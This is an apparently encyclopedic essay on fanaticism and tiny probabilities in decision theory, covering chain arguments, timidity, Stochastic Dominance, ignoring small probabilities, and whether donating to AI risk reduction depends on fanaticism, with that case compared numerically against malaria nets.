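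Each trade has to cut the probability by the same proportion. If the proportion could vary, the probabilities might run 1, 3/4, 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and so on, always falling but never below 1/2. Someone whose utilities have a ceiling would make trades like these. (Utilities are the numbers that expected utility theory averages, and they need not be proportional to value.) Suppose the ceiling is 1 and a sure payoff has a utility of 0.9. A better payoff can always justify some small risk. But each trade has to keep the expected utility above 0.9, and no payoff has a utility above 1, so the probability can never fall below 0.9. A fixed proportional cut prevents the probability from levelling off in this way, since repeating the cut eventually brings the probability below any level above zero.

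### Refusing one of the trades

The obvious way to avoid fanaticism is to deny Minimal Trade-Offs and say that at some point no payoff is large enough to justify accepting a slightly lower probability. Wilkinson grants that this has no obvious problem apart from being counterintuitive, and that some readers will find it easier to believe than fanaticism. Wilkinson uses the paper's other arguments to try to show that it has further problems.

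Suppose someone holds that a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for sure. They might still think that a one-in-a-million chance of saving some large number of lives, *V*, is better than saving one life for sure. If both numbers of lives are multiplied by 1,000, the choice is between a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 × *V* lives and saving 1,000 for sure, and the gamble is no longer better. The ranking has changed even though the probabilities and the ratio of the payoffs are the same. This violates a principle that Wilkinson calls Scale Independence.

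The other possible answer is that the gamble is never better than any sure benefit, however small. This preserves Scale Independence but has a strange result. However finely we divide the range between one in a million and certainty, there must be two neighbouring probabilities such that no payoff at the lower one is better than any payoff at the higher one. Otherwise we could build another chain from the sure benefit to the gamble. At those two probabilities, a chance of saving 10^(10^10) lives is no better than an imperceptibly higher chance of saving one life.

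Letting the ranking change with the scale seems the easiest of these results to accept. Wilkinson objects that, on totalism, an extra life always adds the same value, and no unit of value is more natural than another. But as Beckstead and Thomas explain, utility can have an upper limit even if value doesn't. A cautious person can agree that the thousandth life matters as much as the first and still take fewer risks when more is at stake.

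The caution would have to be extreme, though. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the ceiling, and that a coin toss decides whether someone gets those years or an hour of misery. Beckstead and Thomas imagine an offer to raise the prize to 10^80 years in return for one more second of misery if they lose. Someone with such a ceiling would have to refuse, even though no tiny probability is involved.

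They also break a trade that the timid person refuses into smaller steps. Suppose a rescue has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person judges that no 9.9% chance is better, however many lives it might save. The rescue is then changed so that in one successful case out of a hundred, a fault occurs and it saves only 999 people, while in the other ninety-nine it saves 10,000. This looks much better than the original. The next change lowers the number saved to 998 when the fault occurs and raises it to 100,000 when it doesn't. After 1,000 such changes, the rescue saves nobody when the fault occurs, which leaves a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives. If each change is an improvement, then by transitivity this is better than the original, contrary to the timid judgement. A timid person who accepts transitivity must therefore say that, at some step, losing one life in an unlikely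 case outweighs a tenfold gain in a case ninety-nine times as likely.

### Distant galaxies, ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Timid judgements can also depend on things that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas consider someone who prefers a chance *p* + *q* of creating *n* lives to a chance *p* of creating those *n* lives and a trillion times as many more, where *q* is less than a trillionth of *p*. Suppose that the *n* lives that would exist with probability *p* are in another galaxy and will exist or not whatever anyone here does. The choice is then between adding *n* lives with probability *q* and adding a trillion times as many with probability *p*. The second option seems obviously better, but the timid person has to deny this because of the lives in the other galaxy.

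Wilkinson's Egyptology objection is that if utility has a ceiling, the value of helping people today depends on how close the world already is to that ceiling, and so on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. A donor might then have to study Egyptology before choosing a charity. We can avoid this by accepting Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two prospects never changes their ranking.

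But nobody knows exactly how much value the past contained, and this uncertainty causes a problem even if Background Independence is true. Suppose someone thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of saving *V* lives is no better than saving one life for sure, however large *V* is. Under both options, the total value also includes the uncertain value of the past. For any given level of total value, saving one life brings the total up to that level only if the past falls short of it by no more than one life. The gamble does so if it pays off and the past falls short by no more than *V* lives. If *V* is large and the uncertainty is spread widely enough, the gamble is more likely to bring the total up to that level, whatever level we choose.

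The gamble is then better by Stochastic Dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. So an opponent of fanaticism who accepts this principle must rank the gamble above the sure rescue just because of uncertainty about ancient Egypt.

In the Indology objection, Wilkinson also supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley civilisation and that years of digging could remove it. Background Independence implies that, whatever exact value the archaeologists found, the gamble would again be no better than the sure rescue. The opponent of fanaticism therefore has to call the gamble better now, while knowing that they will withdraw this judgement whatever the archaeologists find. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

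Both objections work only if we assign a lot of probability to extremely good and extremely bad pasts. Wilkinson concedes that what we know about Egypt may rule this out. But the same reasoning applies to the rest of the universe, and the paper cites work by Christian Tarsney suggesting that our uncertainty about inhabited planets meets this condition for gambles with odds of one in a billion, and probably for longer odds too.

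### Giving up transitivity instead

Someone could accept each of the devil's trades and still deny that the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas say their paper could be taken to support this position, though they are not inclined towards it. Wilkinson sets it aside in a footnote, saying that the most compelling arguments against transitivity, such as Temkin's, assume that several kinds of value matter, while his paper considers only theories with a single kind.

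This does not answer Rachels' series, which involves only pain in one life. Totalism blocks that series by giving every outcome a single total, but anyone persuaded by Rachels will deny that such totals measure how bad the pains are.

Even a totalist about outcomes needs a separate reason to think that "better than" is transitive for *prospects*. Each prospect in the devil's chain has both a payoff and a probability. Someone might compare neighbouring tickets by payoff and tickets far apart by probability. This could produce a cycle, as Muñoz's two fixed scores for populations could, even though each outcome keeps a single value.

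Giving up transitivity would block Wilkinson's chain and the argument that some imperceptible difference in probability must outweigh any payoff, which also relies on a chain. It would not help with the rankings that change when every payoff is multiplied by 1,000, or with the Egypt and Indus Valley cases, where the gamble is better by Stochastic Dominance directly. So a person who takes every trade but insists that the first ticket is better than the last still faces Wilkinson's strongest objections.

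### A chain against caution

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) uses a chain of small steps to argue against the view that reason sometimes requires us to prefer a sure good to a tiny chance of a greater good, no matter how great that good is. This view, anti-fanaticism, is a stronger claim than the denial of fanaticism.

Real choices are seldom between a certain outcome and a tiny chance of a better one. When someone decides whether to vote or watch television for an hour, their preferred candidate has a middling chance of winning either way. Voting raises that chance slightly, while watching television makes either result slightly better. Tarsney argues that anti-fanatics should treat such choices like the simpler ones between a certainty and a tiny chance. On this view, they should prefer some sure improvement to any small enough shift of probability from a worse outcome to a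 better one, however far apart those outcomes are.

The trouble this causes is easiest to see if we pretend that 1/3 is a small probability. The numbers below are happy years in three equally likely cases.

| Prospect | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| P2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each prospect changes the one before it by adding one year in every case and then taking four years away in one case, a different one each time. The anti-fanatic prefers each new prospect to the last, because on their view a sure gain outweighs a small probability of a larger loss. But after three such steps, the person has three years for certain instead of four. If the threshold is one in a million, the chain has a million steps and also ends in a sure loss of one year.

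To avoid this result, an anti-fanatic would have to accept circular preferences, sometimes prefer an outcome that is certain to be worse, or say that there is a best possible outcome. Tarsney thinks circular preferences are the least implausible of these, but still a very serious problem. The circle might at least be long, since someone who ignores only differences in probability smaller than 10^−15 would need at least 10^15 steps to complete it.

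A ceiling on utility doesn't produce such circles, so by Tarsney's argument it cannot satisfy anti-fanatical intuitions in general. Near the ceiling, a sure improvement adds almost nothing, and a tiny reduction in the risk of a much worse outcome can easily be worth more. Beckstead and Thomas imagine citizens of a utopia who can't quite rule out a conspiracy theory that their happy history is a fake. With a ceiling, a policy that helps a few people only if the theory is true can be better than one that helps everyone if it is false.

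Tarsney recommends that people who dislike fanaticism take a middle position and have incomplete preferences. They prefer neither the sure improvement nor the small shift in probability, but they don't regard the two as equally good either. In the table, such a person starts with only one preference, for P0 over P3. Each choice then creates a preference that the person must respect in later choices. After trading P0 for P1 and P1 for P2, the person ranks P2 at least as high as P0, and therefore above P3, so they refuse the last trade.

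This allows a great deal of caution without a sure loss, though Tarsney offers no argument that it is better than fanaticism. It also does not automatically avoid Wilkinson's objections, which apply to anyone who denies that the gamble is *better*, including someone who leaves it unranked.

### What fanaticism costs

Published replies to Wilkinson include Bottomley and Williamson's *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024) and Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021). Russell shows that fanaticism conflicts with the principle behind the Indus Valley objection, but does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true.

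If fanaticism is true, then for any payoff there is a second payoff such that a 1/2 chance of it is better than the first for sure. There is a third such that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the second for sure, a fourth such that a 1/8 chance of it is better than the third for sure, and so on without end. Suppose a gamble gives a 1/2 chance of the second payoff, a 1/4 chance of the third, a 1/8 chance of the fourth, and so on. This gamble is better than every payoff it can produce, because the chance it gives of the next payoff is already better than that payoff for sure, so whatever a fanatic won would be worth giving up to play again.

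Now suppose two such gambles are played independently, and one has slightly better payoffs. By Stochastic Dominance, the improved gamble is better. But once its result is known, it is worth only an ordinary payoff, which is worse than the other, still unplayed gamble. So a fanatic must judge the improved gamble better while knowing they will withdraw that judgement whatever the result. Russell concludes that the premises of the Indus Valley argument cannot all be true. The principle that we should not make judgements we know we would withdraw counts against both fanaticism and its denial.

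People who accept Tarsney's middle position have a separate reason to doubt the principle. Russell describes someone who can't rank a wilderness hike against a one-person show, even when a free sticker is added to the hike. One option gives the hike and the sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. The other gives the show for heads and the plain hike for tails. The first option is better, since it offers the same chances of the same things plus a possible sticker. Yet however the coin lands, the first option's outcome is not better than the other's. The same can happen when unranked prospects replace the hike and the show, so anyone with incomplete preferences of this kind must already accept such reversals.

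Fanaticism also leads to what Beckstead and Thomas call "infinity obsession". If some chance of a huge finite payoff is better than a sure modest one, the same chance of an infinite payoff must be better too. Any chance of eternal happiness above zero, however small, would then outweigh any finite good.

The argument about distant galaxies relies on the idea that lives we cannot affect should make no difference to which prospect is better, even if we are uncertain how many there are. Russell uses a result by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane to show that this idea conflicts with Stochastic Dominance if only the number of happy lives matters. Let W be a gamble that gives 2 lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Let X and Y be gambles with the same probabilities but one life fewer in each outcome, so W is better than either. If distant lives make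 no difference, playing W here and again in a distant galaxy must be better than playing X here and Y there.

But one extra coin toss can decide the results of both X and Y. If it lands heads, X gives 1 life and Y gives one less than twice the result of W. If it lands tails, they swap. Each still has the right probabilities, and their total is always twice the result of W. Two copies of W decided by the same coin tosses also give this total, so the pair that was supposed to be worse is just as good.

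If we apply the idea about distant lives only to prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, the contradiction disappears, and the argument for fanaticism still works. But Russell suspects that any good reason to accept the restricted version is also a reason to accept the general one.

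## Does the case for reducing AI risk depend on fanaticism?

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly, or most, in what we should do now. One reason to doubt it is that it seems to favour tiny chances of enormous payoffs, as in Pascal's mugging, a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A stranger asks Pascal for ten livres and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying. But even a one-in-a-trillion chance of that many days comes to a million happy days in expectation, so someone who ranks prospects by expected value should pay. If Pascal thinks the chance is smaller, the mugger can promise more. (This only works if Pascal's trust doesn't shrink as fast as the promises grow.)

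*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) retells Balfour's version, which is closer to a charity appeal. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal that a secret organisation is preparing a disease that will make Earth uninhabitable. The stranger adds that the brewery that makes a certain ale also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 for its electricity bill. The stranger has forgotten their wallet, so Pascal can save humanity by buying them a pint of that ale. Donors to AI safety research also pay a modest sum for a small chance of saving humanity, so we need to ask how small that chance is.

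### What the calculations assume

In 2013 Bostrom estimated that Earth could support 10^16 future lives, assuming a billion people at a time for a billion years, each living for a century. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives in expectation, a hundred times the value of saving a million people directly. Kowalczyk notes in *Saving Fanaticism* that Bostrom does not necessarily endorse this conclusion.

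The multiplication assumes that every future life adds the same value, as totalism implies. If we rank populations by average well-being, raising ten billion people from a level of 1 to 2 is better than adding any number of people at 1.5. But *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) proves that if enough other lives exist whatever we do, the average view ranks options much as an additive view does. Since past people and animals may count among those lives, rejecting totalism might not avoid the argument from large numbers.

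Greaves and MacAskill make a similar calculation for AI safety in *The case for strong longtermism* (2021). They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction at 0.1% or more over the coming century, and estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. The spending would therefore reduce the risk by at least 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, which is 1 in a trillion per $100.

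On their main estimate, the future holds 10^24 lives in expectation, and each $100 spent on reducing AI risk is worth as much as saving a trillion lives. Their most cautious estimate, which leaves out space settlement and conscious computers, is 10^14 lives, and $100 is then worth as much as saving 100 lives. The same $100 spent on malaria nets saves about 0.025 lives, since saving one life that way costs about $4,000.

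These figures come from the 2021 working paper, which later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025). Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence about what AI safety work achieves. They say their argument also relies on how little the world was spending on such work.

### Three different probabilities

The chance that AI causes a catastrophe is much larger than the chance that a whole safety programme prevents one, which is much larger than the chance that one contributor makes the difference. A high estimate of the danger therefore doesn't show that a contributor has a good chance of preventing a catastrophe.

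On the size of the danger, Greaves and MacAskill cite a survey of 352 AI researchers that Grace and colleagues published in 2018. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, from "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The question set no time limit, so this is not a forecast for this century, and the survey long predates today's AI systems. In 2020, Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years. Such a catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential but need not kill everyone.

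Suppose there is a 5% risk that AI kills everyone, and a programme cuts that risk by a hundredth, to 4.95%. The programme then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. If 10,000 people contribute equally, each person's share of that chance is 5 in 100 million. With 8 billion people now alive, each contributor saves 400 lives in expectation, not counting future people.

The table compares this with the cautious figures from Greaves and MacAskill. Both programmes are assumed to cost $1 billion, so a contributor in the illustration gives $100,000. The cautious figures are for a $10,000 gift.

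| | Cautious figures | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| The programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One contributor makes the difference | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 million |
| Expected lives per contributor, among people now alive | 0.8 | 400 |
| Lives saved by spending the same money on malaria nets | 2.5 | 25 |

On the cautious figures, malaria nets do more for people now alive, so the case for AI safety depends on counting future generations, though in the illustration it does not. With the other assumptions fixed, the two causes do equally well for people now alive if the AI risk is about 0.3%. This comparison treats all deaths alike, although malaria mostly kills young children, who lose more years of life than the average person would.

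### Are the odds too long?

Greaves and MacAskill regard fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. They reply in part that the alternative is timidity, which Beckstead and Thomas found also has strange results. They also argue that society's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe isn't especially small. Cycling 35 miles or driving 500 carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. A 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe would be ten times as large as that risk.

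The seat belt example shows that we shouldn't ignore small probabilities, but wearing a seat belt requires almost no sacrifice. A donor to AI safety could have saved lives by funding malaria nets instead, so the donor also has to think that a small chance of preventing a catastrophe outweighs saving those lives almost for certain.

Greaves and MacAskill are less confident about individuals. In their example, spending $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, and one donor gives $10,000. They say the donor lowers the risk by one in ten billion, but by their own figures it is one in a hundred billion. The closest everyday case they can find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which reduces the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear one for that reason. They tentatively conclude that worries about fanaticism don't defeat longtermism, but allow that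 the probabilities may be too small for individuals.

Even an individual donor doesn't have to be a fanatic, because fanaticism is a claim about *every* probability above zero. A donor can accept a 1-in-20-million chance of saving 8 billion people and still refuse the mugger, whose offer has far worse odds.

Fanaticism also doesn't guarantee that AI safety comes first. It implies that some payoff would be large enough to justify the donor's odds, but not that the payoff from AI safety is large enough. A fanatic might instead have to fund a project with a lower chance of success and a larger payoff, such as the positronium research in Wilkinson's example.

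### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers would treat very small probabilities as zero, but they disagree about the threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton's threshold is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of getting tails fifty times in a row.

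Under Monton's threshold, both contributors in the table could count their chance of making a difference. Under Condorcet's, both contributors' chances would be too small to count, but both programmes' chances would still count. Under Buffon's, the chance for the programme with the cautious figures would also be too small.

Kosonen asks whether ignoring small probabilities undermines longtermism. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI catastrophe seems too large to ignore. One could split it into possible catastrophes at particular hours on particular days, each with a negligible probability, but the same method would let one ignore any risk. Kosonen prefers a rule under which we rank all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only those at the two extremes. The future has a real chance of being worse than early extinction, for example because of great suffering, and a real chance of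 being better. Extinction is therefore not at either extreme, so we could not ignore it under this rule even if it were very unlikely.

The future may be large enough to justify spending on AI safety even if we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement. Kosonen uses the cautious figures, on which a $10,000 gift to AI safety lowers the risk by 1 in 10 billion. The gift then saves more lives in expectation than the 2.5 it would save if spent on malaria nets, provided the far future contains more than 25 billion people in expectation. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, this requires humanity to have an expected future of only about 265 years. The corresponding figure for asteroid detection is 600 million years.

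But the danger also shortens the future we are trying to protect. Kosonen discusses a simple model from Ord in which humanity faces the same risk every century. Removing a fraction of this century's risk is then worth only that fraction of one century's value, because later dangers remain. If the total risk is 1 in 6 per century, the $10,000 gift is worth about eight lives (14 billion lives per century × 6 in 10 billion). That is still more than the malaria nets would save, but no longer astronomical. The value is much larger only if the risk falls after a dangerous period.

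### One donor or all of them?

Even if the danger is large and the future is long, a donor's chance of preventing the catastrophe may be below the threshold. If we ignore that chance, a gift to AI safety is no better than doing nothing, and donating malaria nets does more good.

It isn't easy to state a rule that ignores chances in this way. Kosonen considers one that compares each option with doing nothing, groups together the cases where the option makes the same difference, and ignores any group below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is just above 2%, and two space programmes could extend humanity's future beyond one billion years:

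| Probability | Programme 1 | Programme 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 2 billion years |
| 1% | 5 billion years | 5 billion years |
| 95% | 1 billion years | 1 billion years |

Programme 1 is never worse than Programme 2, and in one case it is better. But the rule ignores the chance of 5 billion years under both programmes because that chance is at most 2%. This leaves Programme 1 with a 3% chance of 2 billion years and Programme 2 with a 4% chance, so the rule favours Programme 2.

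Kosonen also describes an asteroid that will almost certainly hit Earth unless someone stops it. Many people each control a defence system with a tiny chance of stopping it, though together they would probably succeed. If they all ignore their own tiny chance, nobody tries and the asteroid almost certainly hits. To avoid this, they have to consider their joint chance of success. Donors to AI safety can reason the same way, and their joint chance is 1 in 100,000 even on the cautious figures.

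Considering everyone's payments together doesn't strengthen the mugger's case. Either the mugger has magical powers or not, so the chance that anyone gets the happy days stays tiny no matter how many people pay. With the defence systems, however, each extra attempt makes success more likely.

It is unclear whose choices joint counting should include. Leaving out future generations or distant aliens could recreate the asteroid problem, with each group ignoring a chance that the groups together should have taken. If we include everyone, we might almost never ignore a small probability, and what we should do would depend on choices in distant galaxies.

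Kosonen concludes that the case for longtermism holds whether or not joint counting is right. If it is right, the donors' chance is large enough to matter. If it is wrong, ignoring small probabilities leads to disasters like the asteroid and is implausible. Someone willing to accept such disasters could still ignore an individual donor's chance, but they would have to tell everyone with a defence system to ignore theirs too.

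### Kowalczyk's two islands

Kowalczyk argues for fanaticism about rescues without asking anyone to accept a lower chance of survival in exchange for a larger prize. In the example, a volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, where one person lives, but has only a 1/3 chance of reaching the large island, where four people live.

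Suppose nobody knows which of the five people is on the small island. Heading for the small island gives each of them a 1/5 chance of survival, or 3/15. Heading for the large island gives each of them a 4/5 × 1/3 chance, or 4/15. Everyone's chance is higher with the large island, so that seems the better choice. Learning who is on which island doesn't change how many people each choice saves in calm or stormy weather. So if it doesn't matter who survives, the large island is still the better choice when the captain knows.

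The same reasoning works with *n* people on the small island, *m* on the large one, and a probability *p* of reaching the large one. Each person's chance of survival is *n*/(*n* + *m*) if the boat heads for the small island and *pm*/(*n* + *m*) if it heads for the large one. Heading for the large island is better whenever *pm* is greater than *n*, which is true for any *p* above zero if *m* is large enough.

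This argument challenges people who ignore small probabilities, since even they should prefer to give everyone a better chance of survival. It is weaker against people who reject transitivity, because Kowalczyk uses transitivity to get from the case where nobody knows who lives where to the original case.

The argument fits the illustration fairly well, because the contributor's 400 expected lives belong to people who already exist. It doesn't directly support counting Bostrom's 10^16 lives, which belong to people not yet born. Kowalczyk's island rescues involve people who will either live or die, and death would be equally bad for all of them. Extinction would prevent future people from existing at all, so we would need a further argument that this is a loss comparable to death.

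Infinitely many possible people cause another problem. Kowalczyk describes two plans for rescuing people from an endless row. Both have a 1/3 chance of saving one person, a 2/9 chance of saving two, a 4/27 chance of saving four, and so on. Plan A always starts from the front of the row, while Plan B always skips the first person and anyone it would have saved with a smaller rescue. The first person is certain to survive under Plan A and certain to die under Plan B. The second person's chances of survival are 2/3 under Plan A and 1/3 under Plan B, and everyone further back also has a better chance under Plan A. Plan A therefore seems better, yet both plans have the same chances of saving the same numbers of people.

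Kowalczyk's principles contradict each other in this case, so we have to restrict at least one of them. Kowalczyk suggests that there may be no fact about which one to restrict, because "better" has no settled meaning for infinite cases. Fanaticism about rescues would still hold whichever we restricted.

Kowalczyk also has an explanation for our reluctance to accept particular long shots. Suppose a reliable expert says that a donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. That is 1.25 lives in expectation, slightly better than saving one for sure. But if the estimate could be off by just 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.25 to 2.25 lives, so even a fanatic should be unsure whether to donate.

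The same worry applies to AI safety, though the errors would have to be larger. In the illustration, the contributor saves 400 lives in expectation, 16 times the 25 saved by malaria nets. If the programme cut the risk by one part in 2,000 instead of one part in 100, the contributor would save only 20 lives in expectation, fewer than the nets would. Nobody has measured the effect of AI safety work well enough to rule out an error of this size.

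### Long shots as optional

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2019) defends a rule that lets us refuse the mugger but still requires us to accept many ordinary risks. Under this rule, an option is irrational only if another is better by Stochastic Dominance, the principle behind Wilkinson's Egypt case. As in that case, a long shot can dominate a sure rescue once we include our uncertainty about the rest of the world.

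Suppose, as a simplification, that the value of everything else is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range as wide as a trillion lives. Saving 1,000 people for sure raises the probability that total value reaches a given level near the middle of the range by 1,000 in a trillion, or 1 in a billion. A one-in-a-million chance of saving 10 billion people raises that probability by 1 in 100 million, ten times as much. But a one-in-a-trillion chance can't raise it by more than 1 in a trillion, however many people it might save. So that gamble doesn't dominate the sure rescue, even if its expected value is far greater.

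The one-in-a-million gamble dominates only if it also does at least as well at the extremes, which again requires very good and very bad backgrounds to be likely enough.

Tarsney thinks this fits the common judgement that taking extreme long shots is optional, not irrational. Whether a gift to AI safety is optional depends on how uncertain we are about the rest of the universe. The work that Wilkinson cites suggests that we are uncertain enough for long shots to be obligatory even at odds of one in a billion. If so, a contributor with a 1 in 20 million chance might have to prefer AI safety if the payoff is large enough, while a donor with a 1 in 10 billion chance is more likely to be free to choose.

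### Choosing without transitivity

A donor who rejects transitivity can refuse to reason from malaria nets to the mugger through a chain of small risks. But AI safety can also come out ahead in a direct comparison. Someone choosing only between saving 25 people and a 1-in-20-million chance of saving 8 billion still has to decide which is better. The Essentially Comparative View allows the relevant factors to depend on the comparison, but it doesn't specify which factors matter most in this one.

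The problem is harder when a donor has many options. A donor might face a long list of projects that starts with malaria nets, passes through AI safety and ends with something as unlikely as the mugger's promise. Each project is slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but has a much larger payoff. If each is better than the one before, but malaria nets are better than the last, then whichever project the donor chooses, another on the list is better, as in Handfield's circle of twelve experiences.

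The donor can still rule out burning the money, since that is worse than every project. To choose among the projects, they could refuse any odds longer than one in a billion and take the largest payoff that remains. But the next project has only slightly longer odds and a far larger payoff, and the donor would choose it if those two were the only options. They would be turning down the same kind of trade that a timid person refuses, and they would still need a reason to stop at one in a billion.
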